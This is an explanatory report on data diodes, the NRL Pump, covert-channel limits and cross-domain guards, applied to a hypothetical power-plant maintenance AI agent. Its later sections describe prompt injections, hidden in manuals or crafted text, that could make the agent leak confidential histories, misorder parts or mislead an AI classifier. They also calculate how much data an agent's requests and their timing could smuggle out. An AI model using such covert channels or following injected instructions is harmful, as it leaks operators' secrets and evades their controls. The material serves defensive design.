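The proxies are necessary because most network software requires two-way communication. TCP, the protocol that carries most database and web traffic, opens a connection with three messages: the sender's request, the receiver's reply, and the sender's confirmation. Across a diode the reply never arrives, so the connection never opens and the sender transmits no data. Even if the connection could open, TCP requires the receiver to keep acknowledging the data that has arrived. Without those acknowledgements, the sender retransmits the same data for a while and then stops.

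Each proxy therefore acts as the other end of the connection for the machines on its own side. This solves the compatibility problem, but an acknowledgement to the historian now means only that its data has reached the inside proxy. The data may still be lost on the way out, and nothing inside the plant will register the loss. Some designs, such as the Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, allow a small, controlled acknowledgement to come back, so they are not strictly one-way.

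### Lost packets

A diode has to make up for losses without knowing whether any have occurred. Take a file of one gigabyte, which the inside proxy sends as a million packets of 1,000 bytes. Suppose that the link loses one packet in a million on average and that each loss is independent of the others. With *n* packets and a loss rate of *p*, the chance that the whole file arrives is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*) = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

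That is surprisingly poor for such a reliable link. Each file loses one packet on average, and a single loss spoils it. On an ordinary connection, the receiver would request the missing packet again and users wouldn't notice. Here the outside proxy can identify the missing packet but cannot request it.

The simplest remedy is to send everything twice. A packet is then missing only if both of its copies fail, which happens with probability *p*², or one in a million million. The chance that the file arrives whole rises to

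(1 − *p*²)ⁿ ≈ 1 − *np*² = 0.999999,

or 99.9999%. To get this result the outside proxy must combine packets from the two transmissions. If it accepts only a complete copy and throws away a damaged one, the chance that at least one copy is complete is 1 − (0.63)², or about 60%.

Doubling the traffic is also wasteful when losses are so rare. The proxy can instead add one extra packet to every hundred, calculated so that the receiver can rebuild any single missing packet from the others. The file transfer then fails only if a group of 101 packets loses two or more. Each group has about a 5 in a billion chance of that, and the file has 10,000 groups.

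| Method | Extra traffic | Chance that the whole file arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Send once | None | 37% |
| Send twice, accept only a complete copy | 100% | 60% |
| Send twice, combine the packets | 100% | 99.9999% |
| Add one recovery packet to every hundred | 1% | 99.995% |

All of these figures assume independent losses, which is optimistic. The outside proxy cannot signal the transmitter to slow down, so if it stalls for a moment it may drop hundreds of packets in a row. The recovery packets could not repair that loss unless the sender had spread each group out over time. Repetition also becomes less reliable. Suppose that when the first copy of a packet goes missing, the second has a 1% chance of going missing too. The file then fails to arrive whole about once in a hundred attempts, compared with once in a million under the independent calculation. Engineers can reduce the risk by capping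 the sending rate well below what the receiver can handle and by leaving a long pause before the second copy.

A live replica has a different problem from a single large file. If it misses one temperature reading, another will follow a second later, but a note that a fitter has replaced a seal may cross only once. At the same loss rate, a plant that sends 10,000 such notes a day, each in its own packet, would lose one about every hundred days, and the replica would stay wrong until someone noticed. Resending the whole database from time to time fixes this. Regular "still alive" messages help people notice when the link has stopped and the replica is still showing the last readings it received.

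### What a diode leaves open

A diode cannot filter data by content, so a plant that wants to release only some records has to filter them before they reach the transmitter or put a guard in the path.

A diode also cannot block traffic that enters through another connection. If FirstEnergy had replaced its corporate firewall with a diode but kept the consultant's line, the worm would still have got in. A diode between the corporate and plant networks would have kept the worm out of the plant network, provided that no other line bypassed it. A plant therefore has to choose carefully where to put the diode and keep checking for connections that bypass it.

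People outside the protected network also cannot send queries through the diode. An engineer who wants last year's vibration data for a certain pump can get it from the replica only if the plant has already sent it. The people who set up the export have to guess what others will need, and for the engineers the safe guess is that they will need everything. So a diode can protect the machinery very well and still lead a plant to copy more confidential data to its office network than anyone there ever reads.

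An opinion piece in SecurityWeek argues that diodes are not worth the trouble because they protect only the network route, while files and updates still have to get in somehow. Manufacturers suggested carrying them in by hand, which is the route Stuxnet probably took, or using a dial-up line, which would let an attacker bypass the diode. According to the piece, a well-managed firewall would be nearly as secure and much less awkward, and the diode's only real advantage is that it rules out negligence.

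The point about updates is fair, and the NRC's draft guide concedes much the same. But negligence is a large part of the problem. FirstEnergy had a firewall with the right setting and still lost track of a line behind it, more because of how people communicated than because of the technology. A firewall is secure only while its managers keep its rules correct, whereas changing a setting cannot make a diode accept inward traffic. That seems worth some inconvenience for a link that only needs to carry readings out. A diode is harder to justify for equipment that engineers must adjust from outside every day, since they will soon want a way round it.

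### Moving data out to an AI system

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which is Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency, and other partners published guidance on AI in operational technology that covers this kind of link. AI systems need a great deal of data from the equipment they analyse, and the easiest way to supply it is to let them connect to the control network and fetch it. The agencies advise against giving them such standing access. They prefer designs in which the plant pushes the data out, or passes it through an intermediate server called a broker, without leaving a permanent way in. They also caution against relying on language models for safety decisions, and want operators to keep people responsible for the outcome and to be able to run the plant if the AI fails.

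Even if a plant computer opens a normal connection to an outside server only to send data, the server's replies come back over that connection. These may be simple acknowledgements, but a faulty or compromised server could send something else, and software inside the plant would have to process it.

| Arrangement | Who starts the exchange | What can come back into the plant |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system queries the plant's database | The AI system | Every query, including a harmful one |
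| The plant pushes data through a firewall | The plant | Replies from the outside server |
| The plant pushes data through a diode | The plant | Nothing over that link |

A plant can follow the agencies' advice with any arrangement except the one in the first row. Pushing data through a firewall is probably good enough for a chart of office energy use. A nuclear plant that exports data from its most critical systems has reason to insist on the diode, particularly if an agent that reads web pages receives the data.

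### Giving the maintenance agent a replica

Suppose the power plant moves its maintenance agent from the isolated network to the office. A diode sends equipment histories and live readings from the plant to a replica, which the agent can query without limit. The agent can also look up suppliers' documents on the internet and order parts. No technician has to carry a drive, and when a pump fails, the agent can check the stock of three suppliers within a minute.

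In return, the plant gets a strong guarantee that the agent has no network path to open a valve or change an alarm limit, even if an attacker puts an instruction to do so in a pump manual. This guarantee does not depend on the agent's judgement, so it holds however capable the model is and whatever the attacker writes. It also holds if the agent looks for unintended routes, provided the diode is the only connection. The plant still has to check for other connections, including any through equipment its contractors have plugged in.

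The agent can still affect the plant through the people who follow its advice, so the replica needs to be complete and up to date. If the record of a seal replacement is lost in transit, the agent might order another seal unnecessarily, which wastes some money. If the link stops and the agent treats yesterday's vibration figures as today's, it could report a failing bearing as healthy. The agent's software should check the time of the last update before every recommendation and refuse to give one if the data is too old.

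There will also be pressure to let data back into the protected network. Once the agent has ordered a part, the plant's work-planning system needs the delivery date, and typing it in by hand is tedious, so someone will propose a link for delivery dates only. Under the NRC's draft, this link would be an exception that requires a full justification. If the plant allows it, text that the agent wrote after reading the open internet will enter the protected network every day. Having a person type the dates into a form is slower, but that person is very unlikely to enter a malicious file by accident.

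The diode does not prevent leaks of the confidential histories, which are now in an office database that an agent with an internet connection can read. A prompt injection could make the agent send them to an outsider, as it could before the plant installed the diode. The replica may have increased the risk if the plant copied ten years of records because nobody could predict which ones the agent would need.

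Restricting the agent to viewing the records would not help much either. The NRC's June 2026 proposal includes such a scheme for safeguards information, the sensitive but unclassified details of how a plant protects itself. Current rules confine this information to standalone computers. The proposal would let authorised people view it from networked computers, while the files stay on a protected system and only the display reaches the user. This is a reasonable compromise for human readers, since few people can memorise a long document. But an agent that reads the display has the full text in its context and can repeat it word for word in anything it can send.

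The plant can limit how much data could leak by exporting less. The agent probably needs the service history of the pumps it orders parts for, but not the site's network diagrams or commercially sensitive output figures. Filtering these out before the diode is safer than hiding them afterwards, because data that never left the plant cannot leak from the replica. The exported data still needs to be protected by a boundary between the replica and the internet. Parts orders have to cross that boundary, so one-way hardware cannot block all outbound traffic there, and the plant needs another way to decide which messages may leave.

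## One-way transfer with acknowledgements in the Naval Research Laboratory's Pump

A data diode blocks acknowledgements, the replies that confirm delivery on an ordinary link. When data moves from a low side to a high side, these replies would travel from high to low, which Bell and LaPadula's rules forbid. In 1993 Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) designed the Pump, a device that returns acknowledgements but limits how much they can reveal. The method for measuring how much information acknowledgements leak also works for the searches and orders that an AI agent sends out.

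### Why acknowledgements can leak

An intelligence agency might want to copy an unclassified database to a Secret network and keep the copy current. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, first considered two ways of doing this in which the high system sends no reply. In a "blind write-up", the low system writes into the high system's memory without confirmation that the data arrived, as with a diode. In a "read-down", the high system fetches messages from the low system's memory. The low system has to delete old messages to make room, but it gets no confirmation that they have been read. If the high system has crashed, the low system may delete unread messages.

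Another option is to return a bare acknowledgement that carries no other data, but its timing can still leak information. A malicious program on the high side could vary how quickly it accepts messages, and another on the low side could measure the delays. This threat is narrow, since it needs hostile software on both networks. Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997), in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, granted that it might seem minor but pointed out that an intruder may use it if every other route is closed.

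A store-and-forward buffer between the two sides helps only while it has room. It acknowledges each message at once and passes it on later, so the low side's acknowledgements do not depend on the high side. Once the buffer is full, each new message has to wait until the high system removes an old one, and the acknowledgement times again follow the high system's behaviour.

### How the Pump works

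The Pump is a store-and-forward buffer with carefully chosen delays. A message passes through it as follows.

1. The low system sends a message to the Pump and keeps its own copy.
2. The Pump stores the message, waits for a random time and sends an acknowledgement. The low system deletes its copy and can send the next message.
3. The Pump forwards the stored message when the high system is ready for it.
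4. The high system sends its own acknowledgement to the Pump, which deletes the message and records how long the high system took to respond.

The high system sends its acknowledgements only to the Pump. If an acknowledgement fails to arrive on either side, the sender resends the message, and message numbers let the receiver recognise duplicates. If the Pump's buffer survives a power cut, messages also survive a crash. The acknowledgement that the low system receives is a stronger assurance of delivery than one from a diode's sending proxy, because the Pump keeps each message until the high system confirms it.

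The length of the delay matters a great deal. If the Pump acknowledges messages faster than the high system removes them, the buffer fills and the timing leak opens up. If it acknowledges them more slowly, the low system sits waiting while there is space to spare. Kang and Moskowitz therefore set the average acknowledgement time on the low side to match the high system's recent average. The mean of the random delay is

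mean delay = *H* − *O* − *pw*,

where *H* is the average of the high system's last *m* response times, *O* is the fixed time needed to handle a message and reply, *p* is the probability that the buffer is full, and *w* is the average wait for a space when it is full.

Suppose a high system has recently averaged 50 milliseconds per message (*H*), the fixed time is 10 milliseconds, and the buffer is full 5% of the time, with an average wait of 40 milliseconds. The mean delay is then 50 − 10 − (0.05 × 40) = 38 milliseconds. The low system gets its acknowledgements after 50 milliseconds on average, which is as fast as the high system can take messages. This is why Kang and Moskowitz could say that the Pump barely reduces performance when nobody is misusing it. If a program on the high side slows down to signal, *H* rises and later acknowledgements slow down too, which reduces the rate at which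 the program can signal.

The Pump draws each delay from an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common but there is no maximum. If the designers had set a maximum, an acknowledgement could only arrive later than that because of something the high side had done.

### How much can still leak

Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case leak at 1/*O* bits per unit of time for a plain store-and-forward buffer, and at 1/(*nO*) for a Pump whose buffer holds *n* messages, if the moving average covers at least *n* responses. If the fixed time *O* is 10 milliseconds and the buffer holds 100 messages, the Pump lowers the limit from 100 bits per second to one. At 100 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under three seconds.

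The Pump's designers also considered capping the rate of acknowledgements. In this example, one acknowledgement per second would achieve the same limit, but the low system could then send only one message a second to a high system able to take 20. A bigger buffer lowers the limit without slowing messages in this way, but it needs a longer moving average, so the Pump would take longer to adjust when the high system's workload really changed.

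The Pump's limit is less firm than the formula suggests. Kang and Moskowitz considered several ways of misusing the device, but for one of them a full analysis was too complicated, so they offered the limit as a judgement. Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues (1997), in *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, called the Pump very hard to analyse and proposed a simpler relative, the Quantized Pump. Its high half sends its low half exactly one bit every *T* seconds, an instruction to raise or lower the data rate. The leak therefore cannot exceed 1/*T* bits per second, and an evaluator can confirm this without studying response times.

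The Quantized Pump needs a large buffer or runs more slowly, depending on the version. The basic version matched the throughput of a plain store-and-forward buffer. With a top rate of one megabyte per second, steps of 10 kilobytes per second and one bit every second, its formula gives a buffer size of about 50 megabytes. A more conservative version, which drops the rate to zero whenever it has to slow down, needs only one megabyte but reached 45% of the throughput.

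*Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2012), whose co-authors include Kang and Moskowitz, found that information can keep leaking indefinitely if the random delays have a maximum. If they have no maximum, the signalling scheme it analyses gets only a finite number of bits through, however long it runs. In practice a device has to answer eventually, and the 1993 paper accepted that a real Pump would need a cut-off, perhaps a very long one. A working Pump can therefore keep leaking information, though slowly.

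| Link from low to high | What an acknowledgement confirms | Limit on the leak to the low side | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data diode | No acknowledgement crosses | Zero over that link | The sender cannot detect losses |
| Plain store-and-forward buffer | The buffer has the message | 1/*O* | The leak can be fast |
| Pump | The Pump has the message | 1/(*nO*) | The limit is hard to verify |
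| Quantized Pump | The Quantized Pump has the message | 1/*T* | It needs a large buffer or loses speed |

### From a 1993 paper to about 60 installations

The first design had one sender and one receiver. *A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended it to a network, where the device also has to share its capacity fairly and resist attempts to overload it. Evaluators had to trust only a small part of the 1997 design. Separate programs called wrappers translate between each application and the Pump. Engineers can change a wrapper without weakening the protection of secrets, which does not depend on the wrappers.

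The Pump returns only simple acknowledgements, so it suits applications that need very little reply, such as copying a database up to the high side. It would not suit browsing the web from the high side, because each page request would have to travel down.

Certification took years. *Metric Methodology for the Creation of Environments and Processes*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by Holmgren and Rich (2003), describes certification as a hurdle to using the Pump in the Defense Department and includes drafts of some of the documents that evaluators would need. NRL finished a hardware version in January 2004, more than ten years after the first paper. *The Pump*, a set of slides from the mid-2000s by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, reports that about 60 Pumps were in use at Defense Department sites, at a price of $3,000 each for the department's customers. The lessons learned in the slides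 include the need for patient customers and for funding between research and a certified product. NRL's *History and Heritage* page still lists the Pump as a notable accomplishment but doesn't give a current number of installations.

### Counting what the maintenance agent's searches can carry

The power plant could use a Pump to bring suppliers' manuals into a protected network that holds the agent and the equipment histories. The plant would lose fewer manuals than with a diode, but the Pump would not stop an instruction hidden in a manual. The agent's searches and orders would need another way out, and the plant can use the same kind of counting to limit what leaks through it.

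*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) uses the standard definition of capacity for a channel without errors, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different messages that someone could send in a given time, divided by that time. If a gateway permits only *N* different requests, each request can therefore carry at most log₂ *N* bits. A request for one of 1,024 catalogue pages carries at most 10 bits, so 100 requests a day carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The limit depends only on the number of choices, so it holds however capable the agent is and however it encodes the data.

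Free text has no comparably small limit. A search box that accepts 500 characters, each chosen from the 95 on an ordinary keyboard, can carry about 410 bytes per search. A hundred searches a day could take out about 41,000 bytes, enough for many pages of equipment history.

Because the limit grows with the logarithm of *N*, halving the list to 512 pages saves only one bit in ten, whereas halving the number of requests halves the leak. The plant can therefore keep a long list if it strictly limits the number of requests per day. Somebody other than the agent has to maintain the list, since an agent that could add entries could write anything into them.

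These figures cover only the content of the requests. If the gateway forwards each request immediately and an observer can time them to the second, the timing of 100 requests in a day could carry roughly another 1,115 bits, more than their content can. The Quantized Pump addressed this problem by sending on a fixed schedule. The plant's gateway could do the same by holding the requests and sending them in one batch at midnight. If it also sorted the batch by catalogue number, the order would carry no information either, and the limit would fall to about 482 bits.

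| What leaves the plant each day | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| 100 free-text searches of 500 characters, content only | About 41,000 bytes |
| 100 requests from the list, sent immediately | About 264 bytes |
| 100 requests from the list, sent on a fixed schedule | 125 bytes |
| 100 requests from the list, in one sorted midnight batch | About 60 bytes |
| A request for every page on the list, at midnight | Zero |

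The last row is the most attractive option where it is feasible. If the gateway downloads all 1,024 pages every night, whether or not anyone needs them, the requests are the same each day and reveal nothing about the plant. The agent can then search the downloaded copies any number of times. Downloading a thousand pages takes few resources, but the stock levels on them may be a day old, which is a problem when a pump has just failed. The plant could allow three urgent requests a day to go out immediately, which would leak fewer than 80 bits a day, including the information in their timing.

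A low daily limit still doesn't protect a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a channel in which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. Its long-run capacity is zero, but it sends four bits in the first 15 units of time. They recommend also asking how long the secret is, how quickly it could leak and how accurate the leaked copy would have to be. At 10 bits per request, 26 requests can leak a 256-bit encryption key, so the plant should keep keys and passwords where the agent cannot read them, whatever the limit on its requests.

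Even an honest request can reveal which pump has a problem, and those 10 bits may be the ones that matter to a competitor or saboteur. The nightly download prevents this leak for lookups, but an order still has to name the part.

The count also has to include every way data can leave. If the agent can email a supplier as well as use the list, the email sets the limit on how much can get out. Most routine maintenance probably fits a list of catalogue numbers, but a question about a twenty-year-old pump that no catalogue covers has to go out as free text, which a person or a guard needs to check.

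## Guards between classified networks and the US Raise the Bar programme

Armed forces have long used guards to release selected information from secret networks to people with lower clearances. Each release breaks Bell and LaPadula's rule against writing information to a lower classification level. Loughry (2014) writes in an Oxford thesis, *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems*, that cross-domain systems exist "to violate security policy in a controlled manner". The US Navy's guard, Radiant Mercury, automatically handles messages made of fixed fields, such as a ship's name and position. Ordinary prose, which is most of what a language model writes, is much harder for any guard to handle.

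### Radiant Mercury

Suppose an intelligence agency stores a report of a ship's position on a Top Secret network. A patrol crew with Secret clearances needs the position but must not learn how the agency found it. Radiant Mercury, a guard between two such networks, edits the report and forwards a version that the crew may see. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2015), dates it to 1992. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) lists 660 systems in the field and more than 420 sites. The systems served an Army programme that tracks friendly forces, an Air Force programme that shares early warnings, and allied forces in several regions.

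The editing has to be automatic because there is too much data to edit by hand. The Intercept's *Snowden Archive* includes an internal newsletter from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, that describes a feed of 1.2 million ship records a day, or about 14 a second. The NSA used Radiant Mercury to edit the records and pass them on almost immediately to users such as the Coast Guard.

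*Automatic information sanitizer* (Brown, Marso and Savage, 2002), a US patent application, probably describes the design of Radiant Mercury. It does not name the system, but it and the Navy's budget document both mention a message-handling component called MAG. An operator writes two sets of rules. Sanitisation rules edit the message, and each pairs a condition with an action, such as deleting a field, replacing its value, rounding a number or removing all free text. A separate component, the Output Guard, then applies release constraint rules to check that the edits are correct, the format is valid and the classification label suits the recipient. A second person normally has to approve the rules, but after that nobody has to approve individual messages.

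For the ship report, the sanitisation rules might have these effects.

| Field | On the Top Secret network | Action | On the Secret network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Name | Keep | Name |
| Position | 36.4127° N, 14.2083° E | Round to one decimal place | 36.4° N, 14.2° E |
| Time | 14:07:32 | Round to ten minutes | 14:10 |
| Sensor | Identity of the sensor | Delete | Nothing |
| Comment | "Matches yesterday's intercept" | Delete | Nothing |
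| Label | Top Secret | Replace | Secret |

The rounded latitude is accurate to within about six kilometres. The crew can still find the ship but cannot work out how precisely the agency's sensor located it. The guard can also produce a different version for each group of recipients, such as a coarser one for allied navies.

An operator can set the guard to delete every field that isn't on an approved list. This is safer than listing the fields to delete, because if another system starts adding a new field to its reports, the guard removes that field until someone approves it.

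The two sets of rules are not fully independent, because operators derive both from the same written guidance on what is secret. If the sanitisation rules omit a deletion that the guidance requires, the Output Guard would catch the error. But if the guidance does not list a field that reveals the sensor, both sets of rules will let that field through.

Image files could exceed two gigabytes, more than many military systems could then hold in memory. In one version of the design, the rules therefore examined only the text and numbers that came with a picture, and the picture itself crossed in a separate file. According to the Navy's budget document, Radiant Mercury can process such messages only with the help of "a reliable human reviewer".

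The system is still in use. HigherGov's *N0003919D0006* records a Navy contract with Lockheed Martin, worth up to $104 million, to maintain and modernise it until September 2029. The Navy awarded the contract without competition because it believed only one company could do the work.

### One message through a modern guard

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote 13 principles for cross-domain products, each describing protection against one type of attack. It developed them through pilots with public and private organisations and tests by commercial laboratories, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a brochure from the manufacturer Everfox, covers them in order, starting with attacks through network protocols, attacks through content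 and unauthorised export.

The NCSC has since shifted its focus from the product to the whole route that data takes. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes cross-domain protection as "not just a single appliance". Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* summarises the new model as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones. The older principles will stay in use for assessing products in the medium term.

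The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives more detail on each stage. A guard built to its advice would handle the ship report roughly as follows.

1. The guard accepts a connection from the Top Secret network and ends it there. It takes out the message and discards the network packaging, so an attack hidden in the packaging goes no further. Many guards place a data diode at this point.
2. A parser splits the message into fields and compares them with a schema, which is a precise description of a valid message. The latitude, for example, must be a number between −90 and 90. The guard rejects anything the schema does not describe.
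3. The guard builds a new message from the fields it has recognised, in a simpler format where possible. Anything hidden in unused parts of the original disappears, because nothing copies it across.
4. A separate component, preferably running different software, reads the new message and tests it against the release rules.
5. If the message passes, the guard opens a new connection to the Secret network and delivers it. If the message fails, or if a component breaks down, the guard holds it.
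6. The guard logs the decision. It also logs every change to its own settings.

The parser is the most exposed part because it has to read whatever arrives. Bratus's *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, a paper from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, recommends generating the parser's code from a machine-readable description of the data and choosing formats that are simple to check. Because an attacker might still take over a parser, the Australian guidance advises that software handling complex files be reset after each session, so that a malicious file cannot affect the next session.

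The test in step 4 is of limited use if a message can reach it without passing through steps 2 and 3. In one remedy from the Australian guidance, the filtering software digitally signs each message it has processed, and the release stage refuses any message without that signature.

Holding all messages when a component fails protects secrets, but people could die if one of those messages is a warning of an attack. For users who care most about availability, the Australian guidance recommends an urgent alert so that staff can switch to another method while engineers investigate.

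New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, sets stricter rules about direction and approval in *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025). Two-way gateways on classified networks must have physically separate upward and downward paths, each with its own diode, and they generally carry only highly structured messages. Designated staff must authorise all exported data, which is feasible for a few documents a day. With 1.2 million records a day, people can realistically approve only the rules for releasing them, and a bad rule can release many records before anyone notices.

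### What Raise the Bar requires

Raise the Bar is the NSA's set of security requirements for guards and other cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information. The NSA's cross-domain office first published it in 2018, according to Green Hills Software. The requirements also cover products that American companies sell abroad.

People in the industry sum up Raise the Bar's central design rule as RAIN (redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and non-bypassable). The manufacturer Owl Cyber Defense uses much the same terms in its guide *Learn About Cross Domain Solutions*.

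| Requirement | What it means for the ship report | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | At least two controls must pass the report | One filter has a fault |
| Always invoked | Every report goes through every required control | Staff create a fast lane for a trusted sender |
| Independently implemented | The controls do not share the same code | One programming error defeats both filters |
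| Non-bypassable | No other path leads from the input to the output | A maintenance connection leads round the filters |

A product must also pass a laboratory assessment. In *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision*, an announcement about its own product, Owl Cyber Defense describes a months-long process in which testers try to break in and check compliance with the latest requirements. Adam (2024) explains in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing, that the NSA updates the requirements every year to cover new threats and any vulnerabilities found. Since January 2022, a White House memorandum has also required agencies to report their progress and any funding shortage that prevents them from complying.

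The requirements have made guards more complicated. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* welcomes the change but expects it to affect cost and performance and to drive out some suppliers. Owl passed the tests and gains if competitors leave, but the prediction is plausible. Testing was already expensive. Loughry, who followed a cross-domain product through one failed evaluation and a later successful one, describes projects that take years and cost hundreds of thousands or millions of pounds. He attributes part of the inefficiency to confusing layers of protection within a product with checks of the work by independent teams.

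Extra filters also add code, and the Australian guidance warns that complexity makes a guard harder to assess. Raise the Bar in effect accepts the added complexity to avoid relying on any single filter. This seems right if the filters are different, but two copies of one company's software would add complexity and very little protection.

Adam describes a strong US government push to save money by moving agencies from their own guards to large shared ones. A shared guard is easier to patch and monitor, but it connects more networks, and the Australian guidance counts those connections as extra places to attack.

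### How little the public record shows

The NSA's public explanation for Raise the Bar is brief. The NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* refers to emerging threats, better security and affordability over a product's life, but mentions no incident. The standards are on restricted government sites, and Adam lists their titles but not their contents. In *Birds of a Feather*, a set of conference slides from Sandia National Laboratories, Bachicha (2022) asks the audience to "keep discussions and questions at the appropriate level". Loughry had to anonymise the products, companies and people in his case studies.

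Adam's reference to vulnerabilities found implies that people find some, but it does not show how many, how serious they were, or whether anyone used one to take data. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how often guards leak, compare guards with air gaps, or tell whether Raise the Bar has reduced the number of failures.

The absence of published failures is only weak evidence that guards work. A guard's owner would probably classify any serious failure, and some leaks may go unnoticed because a message released by mistake looks the same in the log as one released correctly. In the known breaches of 2008 to 2010, code and files crossed on drives and discs, which may show only that those routes were easier. The argument for RAIN rests on engineering reasoning, and proof from experience would require access to classified records.

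### Why free text is harder than fixed fields

A guard can check a latitude field completely, because every valid value is a number in a known range and an operator can decide how precise a released value may be. A comment field has no such range. "Matches yesterday's intercept" reveals a source, and so does "same as we heard on Tuesday" to a reader who knows the context. A list of forbidden words that includes "intercept" would catch the first comment but miss the second, and it would also hold a harmless message about a patrol boat sent to intercept smugglers.

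Brown and colleagues dealt with free text mainly by deleting it. They judged automatic release most suitable where the formats and classification rules are well defined and the free text can be removed. *Infoscraps* (2025) proposes storing each piece of text with data about its classification, so that software can apply the rules. That would help when a program assembles a message from pieces that someone has already labelled, but someone would still need to judge any new sentence.

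Where free text has to cross, a common arrangement is to use a filter that holds suspicious messages for a person to read. The workload depends heavily on how rare sensitive messages are. Suppose 10,000 messages a day reach a guard and 10 of them are sensitive. The filter catches 95% of the sensitive ones and wrongly holds 2% of the rest. Each day it will

- hold 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 sensitive messages
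- miss 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 sensitive messages, or one every two days
- hold 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 harmless messages.

That makes about 209 held messages, of which 9.5 ÷ 209 ≈ 4.5% are sensitive. Even with an error rate of 2%, false alarms outnumber correct detections by 21 to 1 because there are 999 harmless messages for every sensitive one.

Changing the filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table compares this filter with two others whose error rates are invented but plausible, assuming a reviewer spends two minutes on each held message.

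| Sensitive messages caught | Harmless messages held | Sensitive messages missed | Total held per day | Sensitive share of those held | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 2 a day | 28 | 29% | 1 hour |
| 95% | 2% | 1 every 2 days | 209 | 4.5% | 7 hours |
| 99% | 10% | 1 every 10 days | 1,009 | 1% | 34 hours |

The middle row is a full day's work for one person, who should release about 200 of the 209 messages. Anyone doing this every day will be tempted to approve messages by habit. If the reviewer wrongly releases one in ten of the sensitive messages, another 0.95 a day get out, nearly twice as many as the filter misses. The Australian guidance warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as messages become longer or more frequent. It also recommends that reviewers know the subject well, but experts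 are the least likely to have seven hours a day for this work.

Managers could measure the problem by mixing in a few messages they know to be sensitive and counting how many the reviewer releases. A second filter would also help if it made different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, the two together would miss one sensitive message every 40 days, though they would hold about 406 messages a day. If both filters searched for the same words, the second would add almost nothing. This is a good reason for Raise the Bar to require independent implementation, but separately written filters can still miss the same message, such as one containing a codename that nobody has added to either list.

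If the proportions stayed the same at 1.2 million messages a day, the single filter would hold about 25,000 of them and keep more than 100 reviewers busy. The NSA could automate its ship records because they had fields that a rule could check.

### The Pentagon's trial of AI-assisted classification

A guard also relies on classification labels, which someone else has usually assigned before the message arrives. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of AI-assisted classification to start within six months. The trial will use the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), according to Lawrence (2026) in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*.

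The present system has serious faults. A notice to industry in August 2026 described frequent errors, habitual overclassification, a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages, and hundreds of officials working with outdated programs. Overclassification also weakens security because it gives people a reason to bypass the approved route.

If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. An original decision establishes that a certain kind of fact, such as a radar's range, is secret, and other staff then label documents accordingly. Until now only designated officials have made these decisions. The memo's phrase could mean that ACME will make them or only that it will store them. The difference is important because a wrong original decision, unlike a wrong label on a single document, affects every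 document that relies on it.

A guard that relies on labels can release a secret document if its label is wrong. If a model labels 10,000 documents a day and gives one in a thousand too low a classification, ten secret documents a day can reach the guard with labels that permit their release. Several independent filters will not stop them if every filter trusts the label, even when the guard works as designed.

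People mislabel documents too, and ACME may make fewer mistakes. But a single model is more likely than hundreds of officials to repeat the same mistake across every similar document. An outsider whose text ends up in a document might also be able to word it so that the model chooses a lower label, a form of prompt injection. A repeated mistake is easier to correct once someone discovers it, because staff can relabel all the affected documents at once, but they cannot recall documents that have already left the network.

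Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce misclassification but might also make mistakes faster. He added that an adversary could piece together a secret from several individually harmless releases.

Two precautions seem sensible. The guard could examine a document's content without seeing its label, then hold the document if the content doesn't match the label. The department could also require a person to approve any decision to lower a classification, while letting the model raise one by itself. Wrongly raising a classification causes delay, but someone can reverse it.

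### Parts orders and emails from the maintenance agent

Suppose the power plant puts a guard between its office network, where the maintenance agent works, and the internet. The agent needs to send parts orders and email questions to suppliers.

An order has four fields: the supplier, the catalogue number, the quantity and the delivery date. The guard checks each field against a list or range that plant staff maintain and the agent cannot change, then builds a new order from the checked values. A separate component checks that the plant owns a machine that uses the part and that the agent has not exceeded its daily limit. Routine orders need no human reviewer, and expensive ones can go to a buyer. The agent could still leak a few bits through its choice of parts, and a prompt injection could make it order the wrong seal, because the guard cannot check whether a valid order is sensible.

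Suppose the agent writes to a supplier: "The seal on our main feed pump has failed four times since March, always above 90% load. Can you suggest a tougher material?" The supplier needs some of this detail to answer, but the message also reveals how hard the plant runs an important machine and how often that machine breaks down. A filter that only checks for forbidden words would pass it.

A label would not help much either. Once the agent has read the equipment histories, every email it writes counts as confidential and the guard would have to hold them all, unless a design such as CaMeL tracks labels more finely inside the agent. The plant cannot let the agent clear its own emails for release, because a prompt injection could make it approve a leak.

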